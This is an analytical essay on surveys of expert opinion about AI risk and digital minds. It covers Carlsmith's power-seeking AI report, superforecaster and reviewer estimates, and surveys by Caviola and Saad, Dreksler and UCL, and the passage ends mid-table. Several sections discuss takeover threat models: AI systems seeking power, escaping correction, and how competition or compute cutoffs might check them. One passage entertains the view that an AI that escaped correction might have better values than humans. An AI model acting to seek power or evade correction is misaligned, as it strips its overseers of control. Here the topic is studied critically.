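In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than a 10% probability on a disaster much like the one in the survey's first question. In the survey, which allowed a rough check of this prediction, only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave a probability that high. Nineteen people is a tiny sample, and opinions may have shifted in four years, but even someone who works in a small field can misjudge what colleagues believe.

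### Carlsmith's six premises

A single probability of catastrophe gives no clue to the reasoning behind it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, addresses this by splitting the argument into six premises, each with its own probability. The report concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". The premises are that by 2070:

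1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
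6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each percentage assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%. Carlsmith calls this estimate highly unstable, and he raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

Some critics think this structure produces numbers that are too low. Nate Soares of MIRI calls the problem the multi-stage fallacy. People dislike giving extreme probabilities, and even 90% for each of six premises multiplies to only 53%. They may also forget to assume the earlier premises when they estimate a later one. Someone who imagines a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage should probably expect worse to follow than someone imagining today's world. Soares would rather list the things that all have to go right for humanity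 to survive. That approach can err in the other direction, because anyone who overlooks a way of surviving will overestimate the risk.

### What the reviewers and the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report in writing and give their own probabilities. Twelve reviews are public, most with replies from Carlsmith. The reviewers were close to the subject on average, but not all were insiders. They included Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked on AI safety and expected disaster, and the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, who thought it unlikely.

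Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, $231,000 for a similar exercise with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. In September 2022, 21 of them, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, reviewed the report separately. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023.

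Both groups read the same report and completed nearly the same questionnaire, so differences in wording can't explain the gap between them, though they might explain the gap between the two surveys above. However, nobody assigned people to the groups at random, and the answers span two years, so the comparison is not an experiment. The table gives medians, in per cent, beside Carlsmith's own estimates. The reviewers' medians exclude missing answers and count an answer such as "over 80%" as 80%.

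| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible by 2070 | 65 | 70 | 67.5 | 80 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| 3. Alignment difficult | 40 | 57.5 | 50 | 58 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65 | 65 | 30 | 25 |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40 | 50 | 13.5 | 5 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95 | 85 | 76.5 | 40 |
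| Overall probability | 5 | 2.75 | 0.3 | 1 |

Multiplying the medians in a column doesn't give the figure in its bottom row. For the reviewers, the product would be 9%, more than three times the median of their overall answers, because one very low answer to a premise is enough to give a reviewer a very low total.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their final medians imply a 42% chance that APS systems will be possible, in demand and hard to align by 2070, while Carlsmith's figures imply 21%. But the superforecasters thought it much less likely than Carlsmith did that such systems would do enormous damage, and less likely still that the damage would end in a permanent loss of human power. Carlsmith's probability for that last step, the fifth premise, is eight times theirs.

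Overall answers vary widely within each group. The reviewers' ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Five of the 12 reviewers gave 9% or more, and four gave less than 1%. Of the 21 superforecasters working alone, 15 gave less than 1%, but one gave 12% and another 15%. So being close to the subject doesn't reliably make someone pessimistic, and most of the gap between the groups comes from a minority of very worried reviewers.

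### The reasons behind the numbers

The reviewers who doubted the fifth premise mostly thought that people would notice dangerous systems and correct them in time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose overall estimate was 0.5%, argued this at greatest length in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021). He writes that many powerful bodies, including Amazon and the Chinese state, already have goals that conflict with other people's, and that competition keeps them in check. In his view, an AI system that tried to seize power would face other AI systems, some of them built to defend against hacking. Governments could also cut off its computing power, if necessary by bombing data centres. For a takeover to succeed, many different systems would have to fail in the same way at once, including the military AI systems of rival countries.

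Carlsmith replied in the same document that competition among AI systems might not help humans, because humans compete with one another all the time and chimpanzees still have no power. Different systems could fail together because nobody had worked out how to make any of them safe. A system needs far less computing power to run than to train, so cutting off the supply after training might come too late. Carlsmith thought that defending humanity with AI systems that aren't fully under control would be a temporary fix at best.

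Many other reviewers discussed "warning shots", early accidents bad enough to frighten governments but not bad enough to be irrecoverable, and disagreed about whether these would prevent major failures. An anonymous engineer expected that they would, and put the fourth premise at only 10%. Kokotajlo, who put the fifth premise at 95%, thought the world might never get suitable warnings. Soares expected a poor response even if it did. These judgments depend on how governments and companies behave in a crisis, and Morgan, the elicitation specialist, doubts that anyone has expertise in predicting that kind of thing.

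People disagree about the sixth premise for a different reason. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, calls it substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics, and is reluctant to defer to forecasters on it. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because an AI system that escaped correction might turn out to have better values than humans. Another reviewer, Christian Tarsney, raised the possibility that humans ought to have given the systems power in the first place. Two people could agree on every event up to 2070 and still give very different answers, so the superforecasters' 40% may be a value judgment as much as a forecast.

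Some of the gap on the fifth premise may come from superforecasters misreading the question. One gave an overall probability of 5%, though their answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.007%. Another gave 15%, against a product of 0.4%. In both cases the overall figure is identical to the answer on the fifth premise. Perhaps they read that question as asking for the total risk, without assuming the first four premises. If other superforecasters did the same, the group is less optimistic about the fifth premise than the table suggests. Written reviews can help check this, but only the second of these two forecasters agreed to publish one.

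The reviews also raise points that matter regardless of who else agrees. Wallace suspects that nobody will be able to build APS systems without first understanding their goals, in which case people would learn to build and control them at the same time. Ben Levinstein points out that people might hand power to AI systems voluntarily. Eli Lifland notes that the premises leave out some dangers, such as developers deploying a system that doesn't even look attractive.

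### Biased or better informed?

There are two common explanations for why people in AI safety give higher risk estimates than outsiders. One is that people who find the arguments weak go into other work, so surveys of the field miss them. Those who stay would then be worried on average even if the arguments were poor. The other is that insiders know more, and outsiders would be just as worried if they had properly understood the arguments.

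*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence for the second explanation. In a survey of 111 AI specialists, the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as power. Without this idea, it is hard to see why anyone expects AI systems to seek power.

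But selection would produce the same pattern, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Some of the terms Field tested are also jargon from one community, so knowing them is partly a sign of belonging to it. The survey's response rate was 10%, and only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. The safety researchers were also slightly less familiar than the others with difficult concepts in machine learning.

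The reviews of Carlsmith's report are a better test, because everyone had read the same argument. If ignorance of the argument were the main cause of low estimates, reading the report should have closed much of the gap. Yet most of the superforecasters still gave less than 1%. Garfinkel, whose earlier work the report cites several times, gave 0.4%. The superforecasters whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts had a median of about 0.15%, no higher than that of the non-experts. However, people who know about AI in general do not necessarily know the arguments about its dangers.

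Reading a report once may not be enough to take it in. Carlsmith compares the disagreement with that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in which experts and superforecasters discussed their forecasts and still disagreed. In a comment below Carlsmith's text, a participant said that most superforecasters in the tournament had not engaged deeply with the arguments, and that one subgroup had barely argued at all. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then tried a longer discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it over eight weeks. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, neither side moved much towards the other.

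This weakens the claim that sceptics just haven't heard the case, but it doesn't show that the insiders are wrong, since they also heard the sceptics' case and kept their views. That people chose a field because they already held a belief is a weak objection to the belief. Most doctors who study asbestos think it dangerous, and some of them probably chose the subject for that reason. But agreement among insiders is weaker evidence than it seems, and their disagreements are more informative, because selection should have made them alike. In Clarke and colleagues' survey, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Some of them may only have come to think that another disaster would happen first, but they hadn't all kept believing in the scenario that originally drew people to the subject.

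Written answers can help with part of this dispute. They show whether someone has met a particular argument, and what they say against it. Aschenbrenner wrote that arguments for a takeover tend to assume a single dominant AI system. Carlsmith replied that the report makes no such assumption, and pointed to the section with the chimpanzees. That is fairly good evidence that one argument had not got across. It would be better still to send the reply back and see whether the estimate changed. (Aschenbrenner did become much more alarmed. Three years later came *Situational Awareness*, an essay about the near future of AI that Field used as one of the safety readings in the survey.)

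Selection is much harder to detect from what people write. A researcher who joined the field after careful study and one who joined because friends were in it may give the same reasons, and both may be sincere. Detecting it would require information from outside the essays, such as what people believed before they entered the field, or what happens when researchers assign the arguments to people at random.

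The written reasons also don't settle how far to trust the numbers. Carlsmith wrote that reading the superforecasters' arguments "hasn't moved me much", and lowered the estimate only a little. Carlsmith did so partly for consistency, because if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made Carlsmith more confident, lower numbers had to make Carlsmith somewhat less confident, however weak the written arguments were. Carlsmith also allows that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in weighing considerations rather than finding them, and a forecaster may do this well without being able to explain how. Past accuracy is the obvious check, but both superforecasters and experts have since proved to have underestimated progress on shorter-range questions about AI.

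## The 2025 survey of 67 experts on digital minds

Unlike a forecast of AI's exam scores, a forecast that computers will become conscious may be impossible to check even after its date arrives, because nobody knows which theory of consciousness is right. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) reports hundreds of proposed theories and no scientific consensus. It also notes that one recent method for estimating whether AI systems are conscious gives anything from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions. Since nobody has a record of past accuracy on this subject, the reasons people give for their forecasts matter more than usual.

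In February and March 2025, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad collected numerical answers and reasons from 67 people. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), they define a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, such as feeling pain or seeing a colour. They told respondents to count only minds with a welfare capacity at least roughly as high as a typical human's. Welfare capacity here means the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally in itself. An AI system would not count just because it could do nearly every human job.

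### Who took part

Caviola and Saad found respondents through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations and their own professional contacts. They also wrote to people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. Elon University encourages its invitees to share the survey link, but Caviola and Saad asked theirs to suggest names, which let them control who took part. They don't say how many people they invited, so the response rate is unknown. They say they aimed to hear from researchers who had thought deeply about the subject, rather than to represent the full range of expert opinion.

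Each respondent picked the description that best fitted their expertise. Eighteen chose digital minds research, 18 AI research or policy, 20 philosophy, science or social science, and seven forecasting, while four claimed no specific expertise. Only two respondents worked in industry, although the respondents expected companies to produce most digital minds. The 26 who agreed to be named include the philosopher David Chalmers and Christian Tarsney, who had also reviewed Carlsmith's report.

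Most respondents had ties to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Caviola and Saad asked how connected people were to at least one community active on three online forums where these groups meet. Of the 52 who answered, at least half chose 7, the top of the scale. As with the AI safety researchers, the survey can't show whether respondents' beliefs about digital minds or their community ties came first.

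The respondents were not simply enthusiasts, though. Only eight of 65 thought a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be bad.

### Why the survey asked for numbers and reasons

The questionnaire, which Caviola and Saad (2025) published as *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios*, has nine blocks of questions. In each block, respondents give several numbers and have one text box to explain their thinking behind all of them. Caviola and Saad tell respondents in the introduction that the free text will probably be the most valuable part, and that the numerical questions should help to prompt it.

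Several respondents said that this worked. One of them, while estimating which kinds of computer could be conscious, realised that an earlier answer, on whether digital minds were possible at all, had been too low. This person had mainly considered machine learning, the technique behind today's AI, and had overlooked computer simulations of a brain. Others may have made the same mistake without noticing, in which case the survey's median for that question is also too low.

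The survey took a median of 68 minutes to complete, rather than the roughly 30 minutes stated in its introduction. The first question, on how likely digital minds were to be possible, was answered by 66 of the 67 experts, but each question in the last two blocks on digital minds was answered by between 45 and 52.

Respondents also received pay that depended partly on how well they predicted the answers of others in their own group. (Caviola and Saad don't give the amounts.) Organisers can't score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay for it, but they can score a guess about other respondents as soon as the survey closes. The pay therefore rewarded respondents for knowing what their peers think, which doesn't require being right about consciousness.

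### The main estimates

| Question | Median (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90 | 86.4 |
| Someone will create one at some point | 73 | 70.7 |
| The first will exist by 2025 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| By 2030 | 20 | 25.5 |
| By 2040 | 40 | 39.8 |
| By 2050 | 50 | 48.8 |
| By 2100 | 65 | 62.6 |
| The first will come before AGI | 27.5 | 30.7 |

In the written answers, the obstacle respondents mentioned most often by far was a catastrophe, such as human extinction, before anyone created a digital mind. Someone who is certain that engineers could build one by 2100, but sees a 30% chance of such a catastrophe first, will answer 70%. The 65% for 2100 therefore partly reflects how likely respondents thought humanity was to avoid such a catastrophe, and they probably worry about this more than most people do.

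Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, with a median probability of 88%, compared with 70% for machine learning systems. But they gave a median probability of 50% that machine learning would produce the first digital mind, and only 15% that brain simulation would. Their reasons were mostly financial and technical, such as companies' heavy investment in machine learning and the failure of past brain simulation projects to meet their goals.

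For most of the later questions, Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine learning system created by 2040, so that everyone would describe the same future. But the respondents' median estimate of the chance of any digital mind by 2040 was 40%, which means many of them were describing a future they considered unlikely.

Some medians in this part of the survey represent almost none of the respondents. Asked what share of digital minds humans would create on purpose, one large group said few or none, another said most or all, and a smaller group said about half. The median was 37%. In written answers, respondents gave arguments for each side, for example that consciousness might emerge as a side effect of building capable systems, or that people would want companions who really felt something. A related question asked who would produce digital minds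 and listed companies, governments, universities and open-source developers. Several respondents wrote that other digital minds or AI systems, which were not listed, might do it.

### How free text became a list of considerations

The question about growth had its own text box, so its responses are the easiest to trace from the respondents to the published text. Caviola and Saad asked how many years after the first digital mind it would take for digital minds to collectively match the welfare capacity of a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion humans. The median answers were one, two, five and ten years. The mean for a trillion was almost 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never", because a few people expected growth to take centuries.

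One respondent objected that the definition excluded lesser digital minds. Many of these would exist long before any digital mind reached a human's welfare capacity, this person wrote, and "they're likely to outnumber us by so much and so fast" that together they would match humanity within a year or two. Caviola and Saad filed this under "Stipulative suppression", since the exclusion had affected the respondent's estimates. Another entry, "Stipulative boosting", covers the reasoning that if someone has created a digital mind by 2040, as the scenario assumes, such minds are presumably fairly easy to create, and more will follow quickly. The five-year median for a billion humans' worth of welfare capacity therefore depends on an assumption that favours rapid growth.

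The report mostly paraphrases respondents. Caviola and Saad grouped similar points and listed them in rough order of how significant and how common they judged them to be. At least one participant expressed each listed consideration, but Caviola and Saad rarely say how many did, so the lists can't be used to measure opinion. For example, the list for this question has nearly twice as many constraints on growth as drivers of it, even though the medians show that most respondents expected growth to be fast.

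Some of the sorting is also debatable. For example, an entry about digital minds copying themselves appears among the constraints, although its main point is that runaway copying would probably outweigh any opposition to it.

A reader can still judge an entry on its merits. According to one entry, running a trillion digital minds may not require any new kind of technology. If each needs about as much computing as a human brain, which the entry puts at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a trillion would need 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup> = 10<sup>27</sup> operations per second. The computing used to train AI systems has been growing 4.6-fold a year, and algorithms have been getting three times as efficient each year, so the effective amount grows about 14-fold a year (4.6 × 3). The 4.6 figure is a weak point because it describes only computing used for training, and the world's total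 stock of chips may grow more slowly.

### How the mix of respondents moves the headline

The overall figure of 40% for 2040 combines groups whose answers differed widely. For each group, the last column of the table gives the members' average prediction of their group's median.

| Group | Respondents | Median for 2040 (%) | Average prediction of that median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds research | 18 | 50.5 | 42 |
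| AI research or policy | 18 | 50 | 32 |
| Philosophy, science, social science | 20 | 35 | 33.2 |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5 | 32 |
| Forecasting | 7 | 15 | 30.4 |

A rough calculation shows how much the headline owes to the number of people in each group. Averaging the five medians in proportion to group size gives about 41%, while giving each group equal weight brings the figure down to about 36%. If Caviola and Saad had recruited 18 forecasters and seven digital minds researchers, instead of the reverse, and the group medians had stayed the same, the first calculation would give 35%. (An average of medians is not the median of everyone's answers, so these figures are only illustrations.)

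None of these mixtures is the correct one, because there is no census of experts on digital minds and no agreement on who would belong in it. Without a census, the sample can't be corrected the way a pollster corrects one with too few young people. Quoting the range of group medians, from 15% to about 50%, would be more informative than quoting the single figure of 40%.

The forecasters' low median resembles the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk. But with only seven forecasters, the median is one person's answer, and another seven might have produced a very different one. Skill at forecasting elections or wars also may not carry over to the philosophy of mind.

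### Predicting what the others would answer

If respondents based their guesses about peers on colleagues in general, a large error would suggest that the people who took part were unusual. The AI specialists made the largest error, expecting their group's median to be 32% when it was 50%. The digital minds researchers also guessed too low, by 8.5 percentage points, though an error of that size could easily be chance. The philosophers and other academics were almost exactly right, while the forecasters guessed about twice the true figure.

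Caviola and Saad offer several explanations for guesses that were too low. Respondents may have believed they had special insight, or that their peers were too conservative. Professional pressure may discourage people from saying publicly that conscious machines could arrive soon, which would make the view seem rarer than it is. Or the survey may have attracted more people with short timelines than respondents allowed for.

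The error is the same size under both explanations, but the true median may differ. If the survey attracted unusually confident AI specialists, the median for AI specialists in general is below 50%. If pressure keeps people quiet, the true median could well be 50%, and the specialists don't know how many colleagues agree with them.

The forecasters erred in the opposite direction, which suggests a more mundane explanation. The average guesses of all five groups were between 30% and 42%, while the true medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%. Perhaps most people guessed about a third regardless of their group, and the size of each group's error depended mainly on how far its true median was from a third.

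In a second question, respondents predicted their group's estimate of the share of citizens who, ten years after the first digital mind, would believe that such minds exist. The errors were small, under nine points in every group for which Caviola and Saad give figures. So the AI specialists don't seem to be bad at predicting one another in general.

Caviola and Saad also looked for a link between how accurately people predicted their peers' answers and their own views about digital minds. Of about 50 correlations, four were statistically significant by the usual test, where chance alone would produce two or three. None passed a stricter test that allows for the number of comparisons. Three of the four came from the growth question, where people who predicted their peers' answers better expected faster growth. Caviola and Saad think the consistency of this pattern may mean it is real. But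 the same people answered all parts of that question together, and anyone who expects fast growth to a billion will expect fast growth to a trillion, so three correlations are not much better evidence than one. Caviola and Saad also point out that someone may predict the group well by guessing which communities the organisers recruited from.

### Welfare without experience

Caviola and Saad compared respondents' written answers on two topics with the published literature and found them inadequate. The first topic was whether a computer that feels nothing could still have welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for it in a way that matters morally.

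There are several published arguments that an AI system could matter morally without being conscious. Some philosophers think that a life goes well to the extent that its subject's desires are satisfied, and a system might have desires without feelings. Others think that certain things, such as knowledge, are good for whoever has them, whether or not they bring pleasure. A third argument is that a system able to reflect on its goals and act for reasons may matter morally for that alone. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that the major theories of wellbeing imply that some existing AI systems have wellbeing even without consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, calls this claim provocative and says that, if it is correct, we already face the ethical stakes.

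The respondents mostly doubted that welfare without experience is possible, giving it a median probability of 10%. Many supported their answer with little more than a statement of belief. "I strongly believe that consciousness is required for welfare", wrote one. Another wrote that welfare "seems pretty tied to subjective exp[erience] in my book". Those who thought experience necessary said very little about published proposals for how welfare could exist without it. One partial exception was an argument that robust agency itself requires experience, which would counter the third argument above.

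Some respondents knew the literature. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were among the named respondents, and another respondent cited a paper that had changed their mind. The list of considerations therefore includes some of the case for welfare without experience, but it mostly lacks a reply from the majority.

That silence could mean that respondents knew the arguments and had rejected them, or that they had never come across them. Several people wrote that they hadn't thought about the question before or had no idea, which is some direct evidence of unfamiliarity. At least one misunderstood the question, taking a computer's welfare capacity to mean its capacity to help humans. But a respondent who had read all the papers and found them weak might also have written one curt sentence, particularly since this was the last of the nine blocks and most people had been answering for about an hour.

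The questionnaire may also have contributed. It presented none of the published arguments, and in its definition of welfare capacity, the only example of how something can be benefited or harmed was having positive and negative experiences. A question about welfare without feeling would have seemed odd to many people after eight blocks about minds that feel, and one respondent said it "looks pretty weird".

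### Super-beneficiaries

The second topic was super-beneficiaries, digital minds that could each gain or lose far more welfare than a human. The survey drew the line at a thousand times a typical human's capacity. Published work describes several ways in which such minds might come about:

- Engineers might design minds whose pleasures and pains are far more intense than any animal's, because the biological limits on feeling would not apply.
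- Computer chips can work much faster than brain cells, so a digital mind might have many more experiences in an hour than a human does.
- A digital mind could add more hardware and use it to feel more, which a human brain cannot do.

If so, a super-beneficiary might have a stronger claim to resources than a human, because it would gain more from them.

Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital minds' welfare would come from super-beneficiaries within ten years of the first digital mind. The most common answer was zero. They report the median as 7.5% in the main text but 10% in the appendix. Doubters wrote that ten years was too short, that companies would have little reason to build such minds, that welfare might not grow in step with computing power, and that comparing welfare across such different minds might not make sense. Caviola and Saad conclude that the doubters gave little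 reason to reject the published arguments, and that it is unclear whether the doubters knew of those arguments.

Answers elsewhere in the survey partly fill this gap. In response to the question about growth, somebody suggested that welfare might depend on how long an experience really lasts rather than how long it seems to last. If so, a mind that ran a thousand times faster would not have more welfare per hour, which directly counters the argument from speed. Somebody also suggested that welfare capacity might inherently vary only within a narrow range. One answer to a final question about unusual views was that welfare capacity does not differ between subjects at all. These points appear under other headings because Caviola and Saad sorted considerations by question. At least some respondents had thought about why super-beneficiaries might be impossible, even if they didn't say so in the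 block about welfare. That block had one text box for three questions, and someone who wrote about suffering during training may not have gone on to the third.

A low number is not evidence that a respondent rejected the arguments, either. A respondent could accept every published argument and still answer zero because they expect nobody to build such a mind within ten years. Or they might think there was a 20% chance that super-beneficiaries would account for nearly all welfare and an 80% chance that there would be none. The survey collected median estimates, so this person would also answer zero.

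Caviola and Saad propose giving respondents in later surveys the published arguments on both topics and asking how strong they are. That would help distinguish people who reject an argument from people who haven't heard it.

### Agreement with a survey of 582 AI researchers

Caviola also helped organise a much larger survey, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). In May 2024, the team asked 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences, and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults, when AI systems would have subjective experience. The table gives median probabilities. The 2034 figure in the first column is an estimate, interpolated linearly between 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040.

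| Date | Digital minds survey (%) | AI researchers (%) | US public (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 4.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2034 | about 28 | 25 | 30 |
| 2100 | 65 | 70 | 60 |

Caviola and Saad call the two sets of expert estimates "remarkably similar". The similarity is some evidence against the suspicion that the 67 got their numbers from a few online forums, because most of the conference authors presumably had no connection with those forums, but it proves little else.

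The surveys asked about different things. Dreksler and colleagues asked about any AI system with subjective experience, however limited. The 67 experts considered only minds with a human's capacity for welfare, which is a much harder standard to meet, although they could also count brain simulations. Caviola and Saad think the probabilities might have been higher without their restrictions. If so, the 67 experts are more confident than the AI researchers about the same event, and the stricter definition has hidden the difference.

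The agreement also looks weaker when AI specialists are compared with AI researchers. The 18 AI specialists among the 67 gave a median probability of 50% for 2040. When Dreksler and colleagues asked some of their AI researchers when the probability would reach 50%, the median answer was 2050. Those researchers couldn't answer "never", which may have made the dates too early, so the real difference could be more than ten years. The headline figures match partly because the philosophers and forecasters among the 67 lowered the overall median.

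The public's figures are a further reason for caution. They are about as close to the AI researchers' figures as the 67 experts' are, and Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the public's and the researchers' median forecasts. This is more likely because people who are very unsure tend to give similar numbers, low for the near future and somewhat above half for the end of the century, than because the US public has special insight into machine consciousness.

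The two surveys are also not fully independent. Chalmers co-wrote the larger one, and he both advised on the design of the smaller one and responded to it. Some of the 67 also took their numbers partly from published work. One used 0.1%, from a paper on moral consideration for AI, as a lower bound for 2030, and another cited an earlier poll of AI researchers. The two groups can agree closely and still be wrong if they rely on the same few sources.

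The larger survey helps explain why the AI specialists among the 67 misjudged their peers. Dreksler and colleagues also asked people to predict their own group's answers. The AI researchers' guesses were either accurate or leaned towards earlier dates than their colleagues gave. If professional pressure were hiding widespread confidence, these researchers should have thought their colleagues more doubtful than they were, as the 18 specialists did. They didn't, so it is more likely that the 18 were unusually confident people who had ordinary colleagues in mind when they guessed.

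### Later uses of the numbers, and newer surveys

Other researchers have cited the medians without most of these qualifications. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a framework for judging how prepared countries are for conscious AI, quotes the 20% for 2030 beside the larger survey's 25–30% for 2034 and calls them "not negligible". It describes the 67 as specialists in AI, philosophy and forecasting, omitting the 18 who study digital minds, the most confident group. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites both surveys to support a more modest claim, that a substantial minority of experts and casual observers find it plausible that AI systems are or soon could be conscious. Under the model, which weighs evidence about particular systems rather than polling people, the evidence was against consciousness in large language models, though not decisively, and strongly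 in favour of it in chickens.

The experts' median estimate of the probability that conscious AI existed in 2025 was 4.5%. *Digital Minds in 2025*, the organisers' review of the year, describes this more loosely than their report does, saying that most of the experts "assign at least a 4.5% probability". Because 4.5% was the median, it would be just as accurate to say that most assign at most 4.5%.

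Caviola and Saad planned to repeat the survey every year, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared. The closest thing to a follow-up is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated many kinds of risk, including the mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient. It didn't cover when such systems would arrive, so it can't be used to check the survey's medians. The experts' comments include opinions that were rare among the 67. One expert called the creation of such entities "absurdly unlikely", and another thought current designs "very probably welfare-irrelevant". A third considered catastrophically bad decisions about AI welfare reasonably likely in the 2030s.

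The section on AI welfare also notes that the ratings varied widely and that few people commented. Experts on general AI risk apparently had less to say about digital minds than Caviola and Saad's respondents, who filled dozens of pages with considerations.

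## University College London's open question to 4,260 AI researchers

Whereas Caviola and Saad collected dozens of pages of reasons from 67 people, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers one short open question in the summer of 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that only 3% named existential risk, and call this a corrective to the emphasis on long-term dangers in AI safety.

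The survey is good evidence of what AI researchers think of first when asked about their worries, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. The 3% figure depends heavily on how the team sorted the answers, and researchers can think a disaster is quite likely without naming it as their greatest worry.

### From 99,516 invitations to 3,718 answers

There is no register of AI researchers, so the UCL team drew its sample from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, often before journals accept them. The team collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in the categories of artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These had 165,226 different authors. The team picked 99,516 of them at random and sent each an invitation and two reminders, but offered no payment.

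This frame is broader than the communities in the previous two cases because it includes scientists who use AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI, as well as people who build the systems. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, but the questionnaire was only in English. More worked in the UK (11%) than in China (8%), which poorly reflects how much AI research each country does.

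| Stage | People | Share of those invited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100 |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6 |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3 |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3 |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7 |

O’Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6%, using a standard formula that includes partly finished surveys. That figure counts everyone who started, but their results come from the 4.3% in the fourth row. The team kept only people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, which presumably explains why the analysis leaves out 1,058 completed surveys, a fifth of the total.

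Of the people in the analysis, 87% answered the open question, whereas between half and two-thirds of participants in Elon's recent surveys wrote an essay. Item non-response is a smaller problem here because naming one worry is much easier than writing an essay. But the answers contain little reasoning. Many of the examples that O'Donovan and colleagues print are a phrase or a single sentence, such as "Large-scale political manipulation".

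### How the answers became 51 categories

The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories under 35 broader headings. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories, including one for irrelevant answers and one for answers that fit nowhere else. They coded all the answers by hand, putting each in up to three categories. The published percentages add up to about 137%, so the average answer went into roughly 1.4 categories, even though the question asked for one thing.

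The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). The public's poor understanding of AI, general effects on society, and hype followed, each at just over 5%. Existential risk was sixteenth, at 3.4%. No worry was expressed in 1.4% of answers ("Nothing, it's just a software"), and 1.0% expressed worry that progress might stall.

Some worries were more common in certain groups. Women mentioned bias more often than men (8% against 4%), and respondents in companies mentioned hype more often than those elsewhere (7% against 4%). Of the respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable, 5% mentioned existential risk or alignment and 2% mentioned hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who didn't. The team deliberately left AGI undefined, so the two groups may have disagreed partly about what it meant.

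In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of the coding and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. For example, the team defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use and "malicious use" as intentional harm, but their published example of misuse, "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands", sounds at least as much like malicious use. Karanam notes that respondents rarely said what kind of misuse they had in mind, so a second coder might have moved many answers from one category to the other. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how often two people coding the same answers separately would agree, which is the usual check.

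The "regulation" category covers too little regulation, too much, and the wrong kind, so that 4.0% could include both researchers who want AI companies left alone and researchers who want them shut down.

O'Donovan and colleagues write that no single issue dominated. That is true of their table, but with 51 categories it would be surprising if one had dominated. Grouping the results under a few broad headings would have made the leading worries look much bigger.

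### What the 3% leaves out

Four other categories contain answers that a reader might expect to find under existential risk.

| Category | Share of answers (%) | From the team's example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0 | "high-stakes decisions using AI without knowing that is aligned with our interests" |
| Existential risk | 3.4 | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
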